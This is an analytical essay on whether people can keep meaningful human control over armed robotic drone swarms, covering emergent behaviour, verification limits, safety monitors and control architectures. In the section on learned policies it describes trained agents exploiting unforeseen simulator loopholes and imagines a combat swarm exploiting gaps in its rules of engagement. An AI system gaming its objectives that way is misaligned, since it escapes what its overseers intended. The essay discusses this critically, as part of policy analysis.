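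"Unclear how" is weaker than "impossible", and the remark isn't an agreed position of states. According to UNODA, Biontino reported in a personal capacity. The experts agreed by consensus on a separate set of recommendations for further work.

A later critic, Hälterlein (2025), draws on complexity science to give premise 3 a theoretical basis in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*. Complexity science studies systems of many independent parts whose effects on one another are out of proportion to their causes. The behaviour of such a system arises from all the parts acting at once and is hard to predict from its past. Hälterlein argues that a robotic swarm modelled on a natural one inherits its dangers along with its useful properties.

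"Inherits" seems too strong for robotic swarms in general. Engineers choose what to copy from nature, and a group that takes its tasks from a leader robot has little in common with a flock of starlings. Hälterlein also notes that complexity researchers such as Stuart Kauffman look for order beneath behaviour that appears chaotic. The article describes a move towards looser, less direct command, in which armed forces try to keep the benefits of emergent behaviour while limiting its risks. It does not conclude that they have given up on control.

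Article 36, the organisation that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", worries mainly about scale in the published summary of its *Swarms* (2019). Armed mini-drones in "essentially unlimited numbers" raise fears of "scalable weapons of mass destruction". This worry does not supply the rest of the argument that interaction removes human control, because a person with perfect control of every drone could still choose to commit a massacre.

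People tend to leave premise 4 unstated. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report a view, which they trace to an anonymous expert and to Biontino's summary, that swarms are inherently unpredictable and that people therefore cannot meaningfully control them. That conclusion follows only if control requires prediction.

### What UNIDIR replied

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli acknowledge that some may see machine-machine behaviour as inevitably ending human control. They answer that this "may be true in some circumstances" but "is not an inevitable consequence of swarming technology", because people shape what a swarm does by choosing its commands, control architecture and cooperation method.

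Just before this reply, the two researchers concede that there seems to be "no general method" for explaining how the rules of individual robots relate to the behaviour of the group. They claim only that good design helps to mitigate some of the difficulties. UNIDIR's press release on the study, *The Advent of Robotic Swarms Will Further Complicate Multilateral Negotiations* (2020), describes swarms as a possible challenge to an "already controversial" concept of control.

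The concession does not contradict the reply, because engineers may understand one swarm very well without having a theory of all swarms. Similarly, no general formula using arithmetic and roots solves every fifth-degree equation, but x⁵ = 32 is easy to solve (x = 2).

But without a general method, anyone who wants to rely on UNIDIR's reply for a particular swarm has to do a good deal of work analysing or testing that swarm to show that it is controllable. A good result for eight drones does not automatically carry over to eighty, or to the same eight after a software update.

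### Choosing the rules without directing the exchanges

Premise 2 is true if "directs" means approving each message or reaction, but less clearly true if a person can direct an exchange by setting its rules beforehand.

Suppose armed drones compare their distances to a target, and the nearest one attacks. A drone with a large warhead is 400 metres away and one with a small warhead is 900 metres away, so the drone with the large warhead attacks. The designers prefer small warheads near buildings, so they change the rule to add 1,000 metres to the distance of every drone with a large warhead. The drone with the small warhead now attacks, because its 900 metres is less than the other's 1,400. The designers decided how exchanges of this kind would turn out, although no person took part in this one.

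However, their decision still lets the large drone win if the nearest small one is 2,000 metres away, even next to a house. The designers may have meant to prohibit large warheads near buildings, but they only expressed a preference against them. A prohibition would sometimes leave no drone available.

Choosing a swarm's rules gives people control over whatever those rules fix in every case. The rules of chess, similarly, keep a bishop on squares of one colour but don't determine who wins. The swarm's other results depend on how the machines interact, and people control them only if they have some further means, such as a limit on the mission or a way to stop it.

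It is also unclear how deliberately people choose the rules in practice. Verbruggen points out that an operator cannot program "the swarm" itself, because only the individual robots physically exist. Programmers typically get the group behaviour they want by running repeated experiments and adjusting the robots' algorithms a little each time. They do choose the final rules, but partly because those rules worked in the trials, and they may not know why. Their choice is then good evidence of control in conditions like those of the trials, but weaker evidence in other conditions.

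The reconstructed argument is also missing a step, because a person can direct an outcome without directing the interactions that produce it. A passenger who asks a taxi driver for the station directs where the car goes without directing the gear changes. Similarly, an officer can order a swarm to search one valley and leave the drones to divide it up.

### How much people have to foresee

When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 small drones released from military aircraft, planners asked for a flight plan for each drone. No such plans existed, because the drones worked out their paths in the air. As Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recount, the planners had to think instead in terms of a "box", a space within which the swarm would fly. People could still decide where the drones would be allowed to go, even though nobody could foresee the 103 paths.

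This case shows that the word "foresee" is ambiguous. If it means predicting exactly what each member will do, premise 3 is plausible for many swarms, but premise 4 is false, because the planners had some control over Perdix without any such prediction. If it means knowing the range of effects a swarm may have, premise 4 is much more reasonable and resembles the demand in the CCW talks that people be able to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects. But premise 3 then needs proof for each swarm, since a swarm whose members take unpredictable paths may still have quite predictable effects. The argument seems compelling only if "foresee" has the first meaning in premise 3 and the second in premise 4.

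Ten drones can divide ten sectors among themselves, one each, in 3,628,800 ways. The officer who sends them out may not know which division they will settle on, but has little reason to care if the drones are equally good, because every division covers the same ground. If the drones are armed, and one division would destroy a truck while another would destroy the school behind it, the officer has to care which one they settle on.

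A defender of premise 4 might reply that a boundary controls only where a swarm acts, not what it does there. This is correct, since a swarm confined to two square kilometres of a city can still kill hundreds of people. A boundary gives meaningful control over the use of force only if people also know enough about what is inside it or limit what the swarm may attack there.

### Air traffic, procedures and troops

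Most large organisations rely on people who coordinate without a superior dictating every move. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare a centrally controlled swarm to air traffic control. All coordination goes through the control centre while the pilots carry out the manoeuvres, so somebody can control the traffic without flying any of the aircraft.

The control tower analogy explains how tasks are distributed in a swarm with a central controller, but it is less helpful on human control because the swarm's controller is a robot rather than a person. Some specialists consulted for the study doubted that a group with a human in the central role would count as a swarm.

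A closer parallel is TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners. When two aircraft come too close, their units exchange signals to determine which should climb and which should descend, and no person approves the choice. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, a controller told one crew to descend while its TCAS called for a climb. The crew obeyed the controller, the other aircraft descended as its own TCAS advised, and 71 people died in the collision. International rules now state explicitly that pilots should follow TCAS if it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

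With TCAS, aviation authorities deliberately gave an exchange between machines priority over a human instruction, and few people would say that they lost control of air traffic as a result. But the task is narrow, its purpose is always the same, and pilots still fly the manoeuvre. TCAS is therefore a good precedent for drones that keep their distance from each other, but not for drones that choose whom to attack.

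Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare another kind of swarm, in which each robot carries a library of programmed behaviours, to a military unit with standing operating procedures. Nobody can predict how a battle will develop, but the procedures make the unit's responses fairly predictable. They acknowledge that such a library becomes hard to use when a situation calls for behaviour that nobody programmed. A sergeant can notice that a procedure does not fit and ask for new orders, but a drone can do something similar only to the extent that its designers gave it a way to detect the misfit.

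The comparison with troops is the most direct challenge to premise 4. The study quotes the doctrine of the Indian Armed Forces, "centralised intent and decentralized execution", which is close to mission command. A brigade commander neither hears nor could have foreseen most of what soldiers tell each other, so if control required either, no commander would ever have controlled a brigade.

The comparison with an army refutes the idea that one person has to direct or foresee everything, but it doesn't show that people collectively keep control when the subordinates are machines. When a brigade commander leaves a platoon to work out who will enter a house first, human beings still make that decision. Delegation to a swarm can result in some decisions that no human makes.

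### Understanding an order and refusing it

Critics can take this difference further, because mission command relies on subordinates who can understand an order and refuse it. Verbruggen wrote in 2019 that machines lacked semantic understanding, meaning they processed commands without grasping their meaning, and that specialists disagreed about whether machines would grasp an operator's intent in the foreseeable future. Language models have since become much better at interpreting loosely worded instructions, which weakens that part of the objection. But a cheap drone may not carry such a model, and a model that interprets an order correctly may still fail to detect that circumstances have made the order wrong.

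A soldier who refuses to fire on a surrendering crew reduces the commander's control in the narrow sense that an order goes unfulfilled. But the refusal strengthens *human* control over the use of force, because a second person has judged the attack and stopped it. In a swarm, the order may pass through many machines without reaching another person who could refuse it.

Designers can build something like refusal into a drone for cases they have thought of. A drone might abort an attack if it detects a red cross on a vehicle, and fifty drones with working sensors would all apply the rule, without the panic or desire for revenge that sometimes leads soldiers to ignore the law. But soldiers sometimes recognise a reason to refuse that the designers did not think of and so could not write into the drone.

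The comparison with troops therefore holds fairly well for spacing, routes and the division of a search area, where a soldier would rarely need moral judgement. It is much weaker for the decision to attack. If an armed force relied on soldiers to notice when an attack had become wrong, it needs a replacement for their judgement before it gives the same task to drones. It could require a human check before each strike, or limit the drones to missions where that judgement is very unlikely to be needed.

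### Verbruggen's middle position

Verbruggen treats human control as a matter of degree. She uses the term to mean how much people influence the outcome of a mission, and she borrows the idea of a "mechanism for achieving" a commander's intent from a 2016 Article 36 paper. The reconstructed argument concludes that people have no control at all, but on her account they can have some control over a swarm and still have too little.

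She finds limits to human control in every swarm, because a swarm acts as a collective. Operators struggle to follow many machines at once, communications fail, and many commands influence the group only indirectly. She thinks the problem is most pressing in decentralised swarms, which have no central planner, and especially in emergent ones, whose members simply respond to those around them. When a leader robot assigns the tasks, a person can at least inspect its plan if the software displays it. In an emergent swarm, no robot has a plan for the whole group.

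Much of this is compatible with UNIDIR's reply. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also expect less predictability from emergent coordination, and Verbruggen does not think reliable verification of such swarms is fundamentally impossible. The writers differ in how much they expect from choices made before launch. Verbruggen argues that diplomats should not judge a swarm by the standards for munitions, because a swarm can do far more after launch and its parts respond to one another. She concludes that "some type of control after launch is necessary". Ekelhof and Persi Paoli leave open how long, and in which circumstances, people should trust a swarm they cannot interrupt.

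On this point, Verbruggen's position is the more convincing for swarms that look for their own targets, because the people launching them do not know what the swarm will find. It is less convincing for a few drones that fly for two minutes to a tank an operator has already marked, since they may have little more freedom than an ordinary guided missile.

Verbruggen also doubts that a single scale of autonomy can describe a swarm, which involves both the operator's relationship with the group and each member's relationship with the group. An operator may choose every target, which suggests low autonomy, while the drones have great freedom to decide how to carry out the attack. A rule that restricted only the operator's relationship with the group would not limit that freedom.

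### Designer's intent and commander's intent

UNIDIR's reply depends on human choices, but the people who choose a swarm's rules are often not the people who send it into battle. Drawing on Scharre's book *Army of None*, Verbruggen illustrates the difference with two air-defence systems, neither of which is a swarm.

A person has to insert a physical key before the US Navy's Aegis system can fire a missile. For each new mission, commanders also write a doctrine that determines how the system may operate in particular situations. Operators of the land-based Patriot system choose on a display among modes that others programmed earlier, so they have much less room to adapt the weapon to the mission. In this comparison, Aegis is meant to reflect the commander's intent, while Patriot reflects the intent of its designers and testers.

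A commander with more influence over a weapon does not necessarily make better decisions. In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter, and the captain authorised the attack that shot it down, killing 290 people. The comparison is about whose purposes a weapon serves, and a weapon can serve a commander's purposes even when the commander is badly mistaken.

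The swarm counterpart of Patriot's modes is a "playbook" of predefined tactics. Verbruggen expects playbooks to become the most common way of controlling swarms on the battlefield, and she cites work on them at the US Naval Postgraduate School. She objects that they reflect what designers intended and leave operators few ways to adapt when the situation changes. Suppose the designers wrote an encirclement tactic for open desert, and a commander now faces a town that civilians are trying to leave by one road. If no tactic in the playbook keeps a road open, the commander can decline to use the swarm but cannot make it encircle the town and leave that road open.

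Whether control by design counts as human control depends partly on how control is defined. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include the reasons of designers as well as users in their definition, so a designer's choice can count. If control instead means achieving the commander's intent, a designer's choice counts only to the extent that the commander shares the designer's purpose, or at least knows about it and accepts it for this mission.

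Letting commanders adjust a swarm's rules, as they can with Aegis, is the obvious way to give them more control, but it is riskier with a swarm because a small change in how drones respond to their neighbours can alter what the whole group does. Verbruggen reports that engineers mostly set such parameters during development for this reason. If a commander changes them the night before an attack, the new settings may reflect what the commander wants, but nobody will have tested how the swarm behaves with them.

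A reasonable compromise would be to keep the interaction rules as the engineers tested them and let commanders set the limits on area, duration, target types and number of strikes. Engineers would still have to test the rules and limits together, because a tight boundary can change how drones interact. But an officer can judge whether a boundary suits the mission more easily than how much weight a drone should give its third-nearest neighbour.

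### "Necessarily", "usually" and "in this design"

The conclusion that no one controls the swarm can be a claim about all swarms, most swarms or a particular swarm, and each claim needs different evidence.

UNIDIR denies that interaction inevitably removes human control, and one counterexample is enough to support that position. An officer who marks one tank and leaves the drones to determine only which of them strikes it retains control, provided that the officer has checked who is nearby, any of the drones would have an acceptable effect, and there is time to call off the whole group.

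Whether interaction *usually* removes control depends on which swarms armed forces build and how they use them. One reason to worry is that tight control can reduce the speed and resilience that armies want from a swarm. Hälterlein describes military thinkers trying to govern swarms at the "edge of chaos", where they have enough order to hold together and enough freedom to adapt. But an incentive to loosen control does not show how often armies do so. Published accounts of Ukrainian swarms mostly describe small groups whose operators still confirm the targets. These accounts come largely from companies and serving officers, so they are weak evidence that operators usually keep control.

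The claim that people lose control can be true of a particular swarm design even if it is false of others. If a swarm picks its own targets over a crowded town and strikes too fast for anyone to intervene, its operators do not control whom it kills. Changing how the swarm's members cooperate might not help, but requiring a human decision before each strike might. Biontino's remark that it was "unclear how" people could keep control is most useful to a commander or legal reviewer when applied to a specific design, as a question the developers have to answer before anyone launches the swarm.

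## Whether group behaviour can be predicted from individual rules

Developers write software for single robots, but to show that people can control a particular swarm, they have to show that a commander can know what the group will do. Emergent behaviour is a group pattern that arises from the robots' local reactions and that nobody programmed into any one robot. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, include the surroundings among the causes of such behaviour, so the same robots may form one pattern in a corridor and another in an open field.

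### Unprogrammed, hard to predict, impossible to bound

Someone who calls a swarm's behaviour emergent may mean only that nobody programmed the pattern. Often they also mean that it is hard to predict, and sometimes that nobody can set bounds on what the group might do. These claims need different evidence. No driver sets out to create a traffic jam, for example, but commuters can predict the Friday jam quite well. They also know that the jam will stay on the road, even though they cannot tell which car will stop first.

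Bounds on a swarm's behaviour matter most for human control. The planners of the Perdix test could choose the airspace the drones flew in, even though they could not predict the 103 flight paths.

Hälterlein comes close to claiming that bounds are impossible. Hälterlein quotes a view that any change to a swarm, however small, has an "irreducible uncertainty" in its effect on the whole, and concludes that neither programming in advance nor a supervising human can eliminate the risk of unintended attacks. That is probably true, but nobody can eliminate this risk for artillery either. In a study that Hälterlein cites, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, made the more modest claim that it is difficult to predict collective behaviour from individual rules, or to know beforehand whether a swarm's adaptive responses will help or harm a mission. This is evidence that swarms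 are hard to predict, but it doesn't settle whether people can bound their behaviour.

### Four drones that agree on a number

Some emergent behaviour is easy to predict. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, analyse a rule by which robots reach agreement through their neighbours alone. Suppose four drones fly in a line, and each can talk only to the drones next to it. They have measured the wind at 0, 4, 8 and 20 km/h and need one common figure. In every round, each drone moves its figure part of the way towards those of its neighbours:

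xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) + ε Σ (xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k))

Here xᵢ(k) is drone i's figure after k rounds, the sum runs over its neighbours j, and ε is the step size. With ε = 0.25, the third drone's figure goes from 8 to 8 + 0.25 × ((4 − 8) + (20 − 8)) = 10.

| Round | Drone A | Drone B | Drone C | Drone D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 17 | 32 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 4.75 | 10.25 | 15.25 | 32 |
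| 20 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 32 |

The sum stays at 32 because the links are two-way. In the first round, B's figure pulls A up by 1 and A's figure pulls B down by 1, so the two changes cancel. The same happens between every pair of neighbours.

The figures converge if ε is below 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours any drone has. In this line that number is 2, so the condition is ε below 0.5. Each new figure is then a weighted average of the drone's own old figure and those of its neighbours, with every weight positive, so the highest figure cannot rise and the lowest cannot fall. If the network is connected, meaning that a chain of links joins every drone to every other, any remaining difference must include a difference between some pair of neighbours, and their updates keep reducing it. The process can settle only when all four figures are equal, and since they add up to 32,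 each must be 8.

Too large a step ε prevents agreement. Two drones with ε = 1 adopt each other's figures and swap 0 and 10 for ever. With ε = 1.5, the gap between them doubles every round. Olfati-Saber and colleagues note that some researchers have repeatedly made the mistake of setting ε exactly at the limit. If some links are one-way, the drones still agree, provided that information from each can reach all the others, but generally on an average that gives some drones more weight. The guarantee also holds only if every drone follows the rule, because if one never updates its figure, all the others converge on that figure.

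The group's rule doesn't contain the number 8, but a developer who knows the drones' starting figures can calculate by hand that the group will settle on it. The developer also knows beforehand that no drone's figure will leave the range from 0 to 20. Watching a single drone would be less informative, because a drone can move away from the final answer before returning to it. Drone C starts at 8, moves to 10.25, and takes many rounds to come back.

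The prediction also holds for very large groups, and the rule would find the average of a million members even if each talked to only six others. The time this takes depends on who is linked to whom. For 1,000 members with ten links each, Olfati-Saber and colleagues report that a network with some random long-distance links can score more than 1,500 times higher on the standard measure of speed than one that links only nearest neighbours. Two swarms with the same rule and the same number of links could therefore reach the same answer at very different times, which would matter to an officer waiting to give the next order.

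### A flock that can lose its common direction

The averaging rule is easy to analyse because it is linear, so that doubling all the starting figures doubles every later one. Flocking is not linear, and it is much more sensitive to conditions. Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues (1995), in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, simulated points that move across a square at constant speed and reappear on the opposite side when they leave it. In every step, each point takes the average direction of all the points within a distance r, including itself, and adds a random error:

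θ(t+1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ + Δθ

θ is the point's heading, and the angle brackets stand for the average over the neighbourhood. The error Δθ is equally likely to fall anywhere between −η/2 and η/2, so η sets the amount of noise.

To measure order, the physicists added up the velocities of all N points as arrows and divided the length of the result by N times the speed v:

vₐ = |v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N| / (N·v)

If four points all head north, vₐ is 1. If two head north and two south, the arrows cancel and vₐ is 0. If two head north and two east, vₐ is about 0.71.

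The simulations with 300 points produced quite different patterns from the same rule. In a small square with little noise, all the points eventually moved in one direction. With the same low noise but a square 25 times larger in area, separate groups formed and moved in different directions. In a fairly crowded square with noise of up to 57 degrees to either side, the points moved almost at random.

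Vicsek and colleagues estimated that, at a density of 0.4 points per unit of area, a very large flock loses its common direction when noise reaches a threshold of η ≈ 2.9, or errors of up to 83 degrees either way. Just below the threshold, order varies roughly as (2.9 − η)^0.45, so it falls more steeply as noise approaches the threshold. By this formula, the last 1% of noise before the threshold removes about five times as much order as the average 1% over the preceding 9%. Falling density has a similar effect, so a flock that loses enough members can lose its common direction even though every survivor still follows the rule and sees as well as before.

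In the orderly case, the points all move in the same direction, but that direction depends on their random starting headings and errors. A commander who knows only that a swarm like this will stay together therefore cannot predict where it will go. However, each point moves 0.03 units per step, so after 100 steps it cannot be more than 3 units from its start, whatever the noise.

Physicists have since argued about how the order disappears. *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) uses simulations of up to 131,044 points to defend the original finding that order is lost gradually, and shows that the threshold depends on the system's size as well as its density. *Transient phases in the Vicsek model of flocking* (2018) cites a later view that the change is more like the one between a gas and a liquid. Such a system can stay in one state long after conditions favour the other, and may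 not return to its old state when the change in conditions is reversed. A swarm with this property could stay ordered throughout a long test and then break up on the next flight in the same wind.

Real drones have collision avoidance, assigned tasks and imperfect radios, so the value 2.9 does not apply to them. But a real swarm may have its own thresholds, so a test with forty drones in light wind may not show how the swarm would behave in a gale with only fifteen drones left.

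### Why engineers cannot try every case

Few swarms have a formula that predicts their behaviour, as averaging does. Developers mostly run the software many times in simulation, under varied conditions, and count the failures. This can miss rare failures. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, because a swarm with that rate has about a 5% chance of completing them all (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The calculation also assumes that the simulated conditions resemble the real ones.

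Model checking is more thorough because a program goes through every state that a mathematical model of the system can reach. The program either confirms that a property always holds or produces a sequence of events that breaks it. Probabilistic model checking also calculates how likely the failure is.

The number of possible states limits the size of swarm that a computer can check. A robot that can face in four directions on an 8-by-8 grid has 64 × 4 = 256 possible states. Each additional robot multiplies the total by 256, so three robots have about 17 million joint states and ten have more than 10²⁴. Including batteries, messages or wind in the model would add more. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (2015) reports that earlier researchers could check no more than three robots on an 8-by-8 grid and had to extrapolate to larger swarms. Treating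 equivalent arrangements of the robots as one allowed a computer to check somewhat larger cases. The limit is tighter when the model stays close to the robots' real control software. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) cites experiments in which checking was feasible only for fewer than four robots.

Extrapolating from one swarm size to another is risky. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, raises the question of whether a property proved for n robots also holds for n + 1 or n − 1. This question arises routinely for military swarms, whose operators expect to lose some robots.

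Group behaviour can sometimes be predicted from individual rules. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), a conventional program could not finish building a model of 90 robots within an hour. A second program checked two robots in under a tenth of a second, and a mathematical argument extended the result to any number of robots. The argument covers only a certain class of systems.

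Prediction also has limits that faster computers will not remove. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues, 2017) examines simple robots that move between positions on a ring. It proves that if the robots move at their own pace, no general procedure can decide for every algorithm whether it is safe on rings of all sizes. The paper also shows that safety can be decided when the robots move in step, and for one class of algorithms even when they do not. Engineers can therefore work within this limit by choosing an algorithm they know how to verify.

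### Five robots and a fire exit

Abeywickrama and colleagues, at the University of Bristol, combined several methods on one small swarm. Five robots wandered at random in a mock cloakroom 3.7 metres square, picked up carriers and took them to a deposit area along one wall. Two of the requirements were that no robot should ever enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and that no more than one robot at a time should enter the amber zone around it.

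The researchers ran 1,000 simple simulations of 200 seconds each and ten that were more realistic. They used the results to build a model for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. The model counted how many robots were in each of six states, such as searching or avoiding an obstacle, instead of tracking every robot separately. Fifty robots with six states each have 6⁵⁰ joint states, or about 8 × 10³⁸, but only about 3.5 million possible sets of counts. The counts do not show which robot is where, so the researchers had to add the zones to the model separately.

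The swarm failed the fire-exit requirement in both kinds of simulation, in the model checker PRISM, and in five trials with real robots. PRISM produced a sequence of events in which a robot was in the red zone by the eleventh time step. The swarm failed because the robots' software contained no information about the exit.

| Average time per 200-second trial | Realistic simulation | Real robots |
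|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The simulation correctly predicted that the swarm would break the rule but badly underestimated how often. The real figure for two or more robots in the amber zone was four times as high, though five trials are too few to tell how much of the gap was chance. A developer who had relied on the simulation to decide that "eleven seconds is tolerable" would have been surprised by the real result. The model checker could not have corrected the error, because its probabilities came from the simulations.

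As a remedy, the researchers propose putting a radio beacon at the fire exit and changing the robots so that they avoid the area around it. If the beacon and the avoidance software work, no robot would block the exit, and nobody would have to predict where five robots moving at random will go.

### Limits that each drone enforces

The same idea can work in flight. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) gave eight drones a way to override a dangerous group command. Twice a second, each drone calculates a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds, given its speed and GPS error, and broadcasts it to the others. If a drone detects that its box overlaps another's, it brakes and hovers until the ground station gives the all-clear.

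Suppose two drones are 60 metres apart and fly straight at each other at 10 metres a second. If their positions may be wrong by 1.5 metres and their speeds by 1.5 metres a second, a box covering everywhere each drone could be within four seconds extends 1.5 + 11.5 × 4 = 47.5 metres towards the other. The boxes overlap, so both drones stop. At 2 metres a second, each box extends only 15.5 metres and the drones carry on. The same margins would also cause false alarms by stopping two drones that were flying safely side by side less than 15 metres apart.

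To test the system outdoors, the researchers sent all eight drones to the same point at the same height, as faulty swarm software might. The drones detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds ahead, and avoided every one. Each drone only had to compare its own box with the other seven drones' boxes, without predicting the swarm's behaviour.

The radio was the weak point, with only about 60% of messages arriving. The researchers calculated that at least one of five consecutive messages gets through with a probability of 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. This assumes that each message is lost independently, but a jammer can block all five at once. The onboard computers could in theory have handled nearly 4,000 drones, but the radio network would have failed with far fewer.

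Outdoor tests like this are rare. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 research papers on swarms and found that 8% included any outdoor experiment and only 1% involved more than three drones. Laboratories usually have precise camera tracking, good Wi-Fi and no wind, so, as Verbruggen points out, they leave out the noise that causes much of the unpredictability. She adds that errors in emergent swarms are hard to reproduce, so a developer who sees something odd once may never see it again. In one of the Phillips flights, two of the eight drones had much longer worst-case message delays than the others, although all had the same hardware and software, and the researchers did not establish why.

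*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such limits into separate hardware. Each drone carries a monitor that the swarm software cannot override. The monitor lands the drone if the satellite signal becomes too poor, sends it home if it loses contact with the swarm, and caps its speed if a motor or the battery weakens. It also reports the drone's condition so that working drones nearby can take over its tasks. The design is meant to keep uncontrolled crashes below one in ten million flight hours, for which the monitor would have to detect more than 99.91% of the faults that endanger flight. These figures come from a reliability model, and nobody has yet built or flown the system.

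An armed force could put a boundary, a shutdown time and a lock on the warhead into a monitor like this, where the swarm software could not override them. However, a monitor can enforce only what the drone can measure, such as position and time, and a drone cannot easily determine whether the people beside a truck are civilians.

### When the rules are learned

Developers can also use a computer to find the rules of cooperation. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, simulated robots attempt a task millions of times, and a training program adjusts their neural networks to favour behaviour that scored highly. The result is a policy, which determines a robot's next action from what it senses.

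Learned policies weaken the argument that people control a swarm by choosing its rules. People choose the score and the training scenarios, but training produces whatever rules raise the score. In an experiment OpenAI published in 2019, simulated agents played hide-and-seek in teams, with movable boxes and ramps. Some seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it over the hiders' walls, which the researchers had not known their simulator allowed. A combat swarm that learned a comparable trick might exploit a gap in its rules of engagement.

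If the developers stop training the policy before the tests, the network is as fixed as a handwritten rule, and they can run it as often as they like. But they can't reason from the rule to the result, as anyone can with the averaging formula. If the drones continue to learn in the field, even the tests lose much of their value, because the policy in use is no longer the one that passed them.

Robots that learn to cooperate by training only with copies of themselves may also come to depend on habits that outsiders don't share, such as always passing on the left. If an army updates half its drones, the two halves might cooperate badly with each other, even if each works well on its own.

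Verification methods for learned systems are developing. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes a trend towards generating a robot's controller directly from a formal statement of what it should do, with a guaranteed probability of success. It also mentions a framework that accounts for deep-learning perception. Such a guarantee applies to the mathematical model, so its reliability in practice depends on the accuracy of the error rates in that model, such as how often image recognition misclassifies a tractor as a tank.

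Giacomossi and colleagues more pragmatically treat the swarm's planning software as untrusted and rely on the independent monitor to contain it. Aviation engineers developed this arrangement for complex software in general, including AI planners. Its great advantage is that nobody needs to understand the policy to contain it. It is probably the best protection available today for learned policies, but it has the same limitation, which is that containing a policy does not make it choose targets well.

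### When two swarms meet

All these methods assume that the developers know the rules by which the robots interact. When a swarm meets an enemy's swarm, the developers know only their own swarm's rules. Verbruggen considers emergence even more problematic in such encounters, and Hälterlein reports a concern that interaction between swarms could escalate a conflict.

A harmless case from 2011 shows how two sensible rules can combine badly. Two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for the same textbook on fly genetics. One program charged 0.9983 times the other seller's price, to be slightly cheaper, while the other charged about 1.27 times the first seller's price. Each pair of adjustments multiplied the prices by 0.9983 × 1.27, or about 1.27, and the higher price eventually passed $23 million. Either program would have set a stable price if the competitor's price had been fixed.

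Suppose that one army's swarm sends 20% more drones towards a border than it detects on the other side, and the opposing swarm follows the same rule. Fifty drones on one side lead to 60 on the other, then 72, then 86, and soon more than 100. If the opposing swarm instead sent 30% fewer than it detected, the numbers would shrink, because each full exchange would multiply them by 1.2 × 0.7, or 0.84. Whether the numbers grow or shrink depends on the product of the two factors, but each army's engineers know only their own factor and cannot learn the other by testing on their own side.

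They can still limit their own side's part in the encounter. If they let the swarm send at most 60 drones without a person's approval, that limit holds whatever the enemy does, as do boundaries and shutdown times. The cap does not limit the encounter as a whole, though, because the other swarm may keep growing and may attack.

An enemy also makes test results less reliable, because tests measure how often a swarm fails under conditions the testers chose. If a pattern of decoys confuses the swarm in 1% of random trials, an enemy who discovers that pattern will use it every time. Some safety measures would fail against an enemy or even help one. The system that Phillips and colleagues tested needs every drone to broadcast where it might go, which hostile drones will not do. A monitor that lands a drone when its satellite signal fails makes sense in a civilian search, but at a front where both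 sides jam those signals, it would let the enemy bring down the whole swarm with a jammer. An army would need a different rule for combat, such as having the drone navigate by camera with its warhead locked.

Swarms may also meet when nobody intends to fight. Verbruggen warns that an unarmed swarm might stray into foreign airspace, and that the other side would probably be unable to tell whether it was armed. If a defending swarm may attack intruders without human approval, a navigation error could lead to the first shots even though the swarm's rules worked as designed. Requiring a person to approve the first attack would give the two governments a chance to talk before any shots are fired, but would slow the defence if the intruders turned out to be armed.

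## Control architectures: how an order reaches the swarm

A swarm's control architecture determines how a person's decision to approve an attack or call it off reaches the robots, and who assigns their tasks. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe four architectures: centralised, hierarchical, ensemble-level and behavioural. To compare them, suppose an officer orders a swarm to search an airfield for missile launchers and attack any it finds.

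### Centralised control

The officer's order goes to one robot, the central controller, which gives every other robot its own task, such as searching a particular hangar. The other robots do not cooperate directly. If one runs low on battery, it reports this to the controller, which sends a replacement.

If the swarm loses an ordinary member, the controller can reassign that robot's hangar, but losing the controller can cripple the whole swarm unless the designers have arranged a succession. The robot with the lowest tail number might take over, for example, or the one flying highest. The successor needs the necessary computing power and software, so a swarm of cheap drones with a single capable leader has no successor. Succession can also go wrong when every robot is still working. If a hill blocks the radio between two halves of the swarm, the half without the controller may treat it as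 lost and appoint another. The swarm then has two controllers, and the officer's next order may reach only one of them.

Centralised control does well on the tests of anticipation and limits. The whole plan exists in one place, where the officer can check it. A cap of five strikes is easy to enforce, because the controller can stop after assigning five attacks. Intervention is less certain. The officer can halt the whole swarm by reaching one robot, but no order gets through if that robot is out of contact. An enemy who takes over the controller also gains the entire swarm. Scharre considers it an advantage of decentralised swarms that nobody can hijack them as a whole.

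### Hierarchical control

The officer's order goes to several leader robots. One leader might take the hangars and another the runway, and each assigns tasks to its own squad. In a large swarm, the squad leaders may take their orders from higher-level leaders.

If a leader crashes, its squad loses contact with the officer, but the other squads continue. Depending on their programming, the stranded robots might finish their last task, fly home or join another squad. *sVIRGO* (2026) distinguishes between hierarchies with leaders fixed before launch and hierarchies that reorganise themselves as conditions change. Reorganising helps a swarm cope with losses, but keeping all levels consistent without long delays remains an open problem, particularly in very large swarms. For example, one squad could act on the officer's new order while another still follows the old one.

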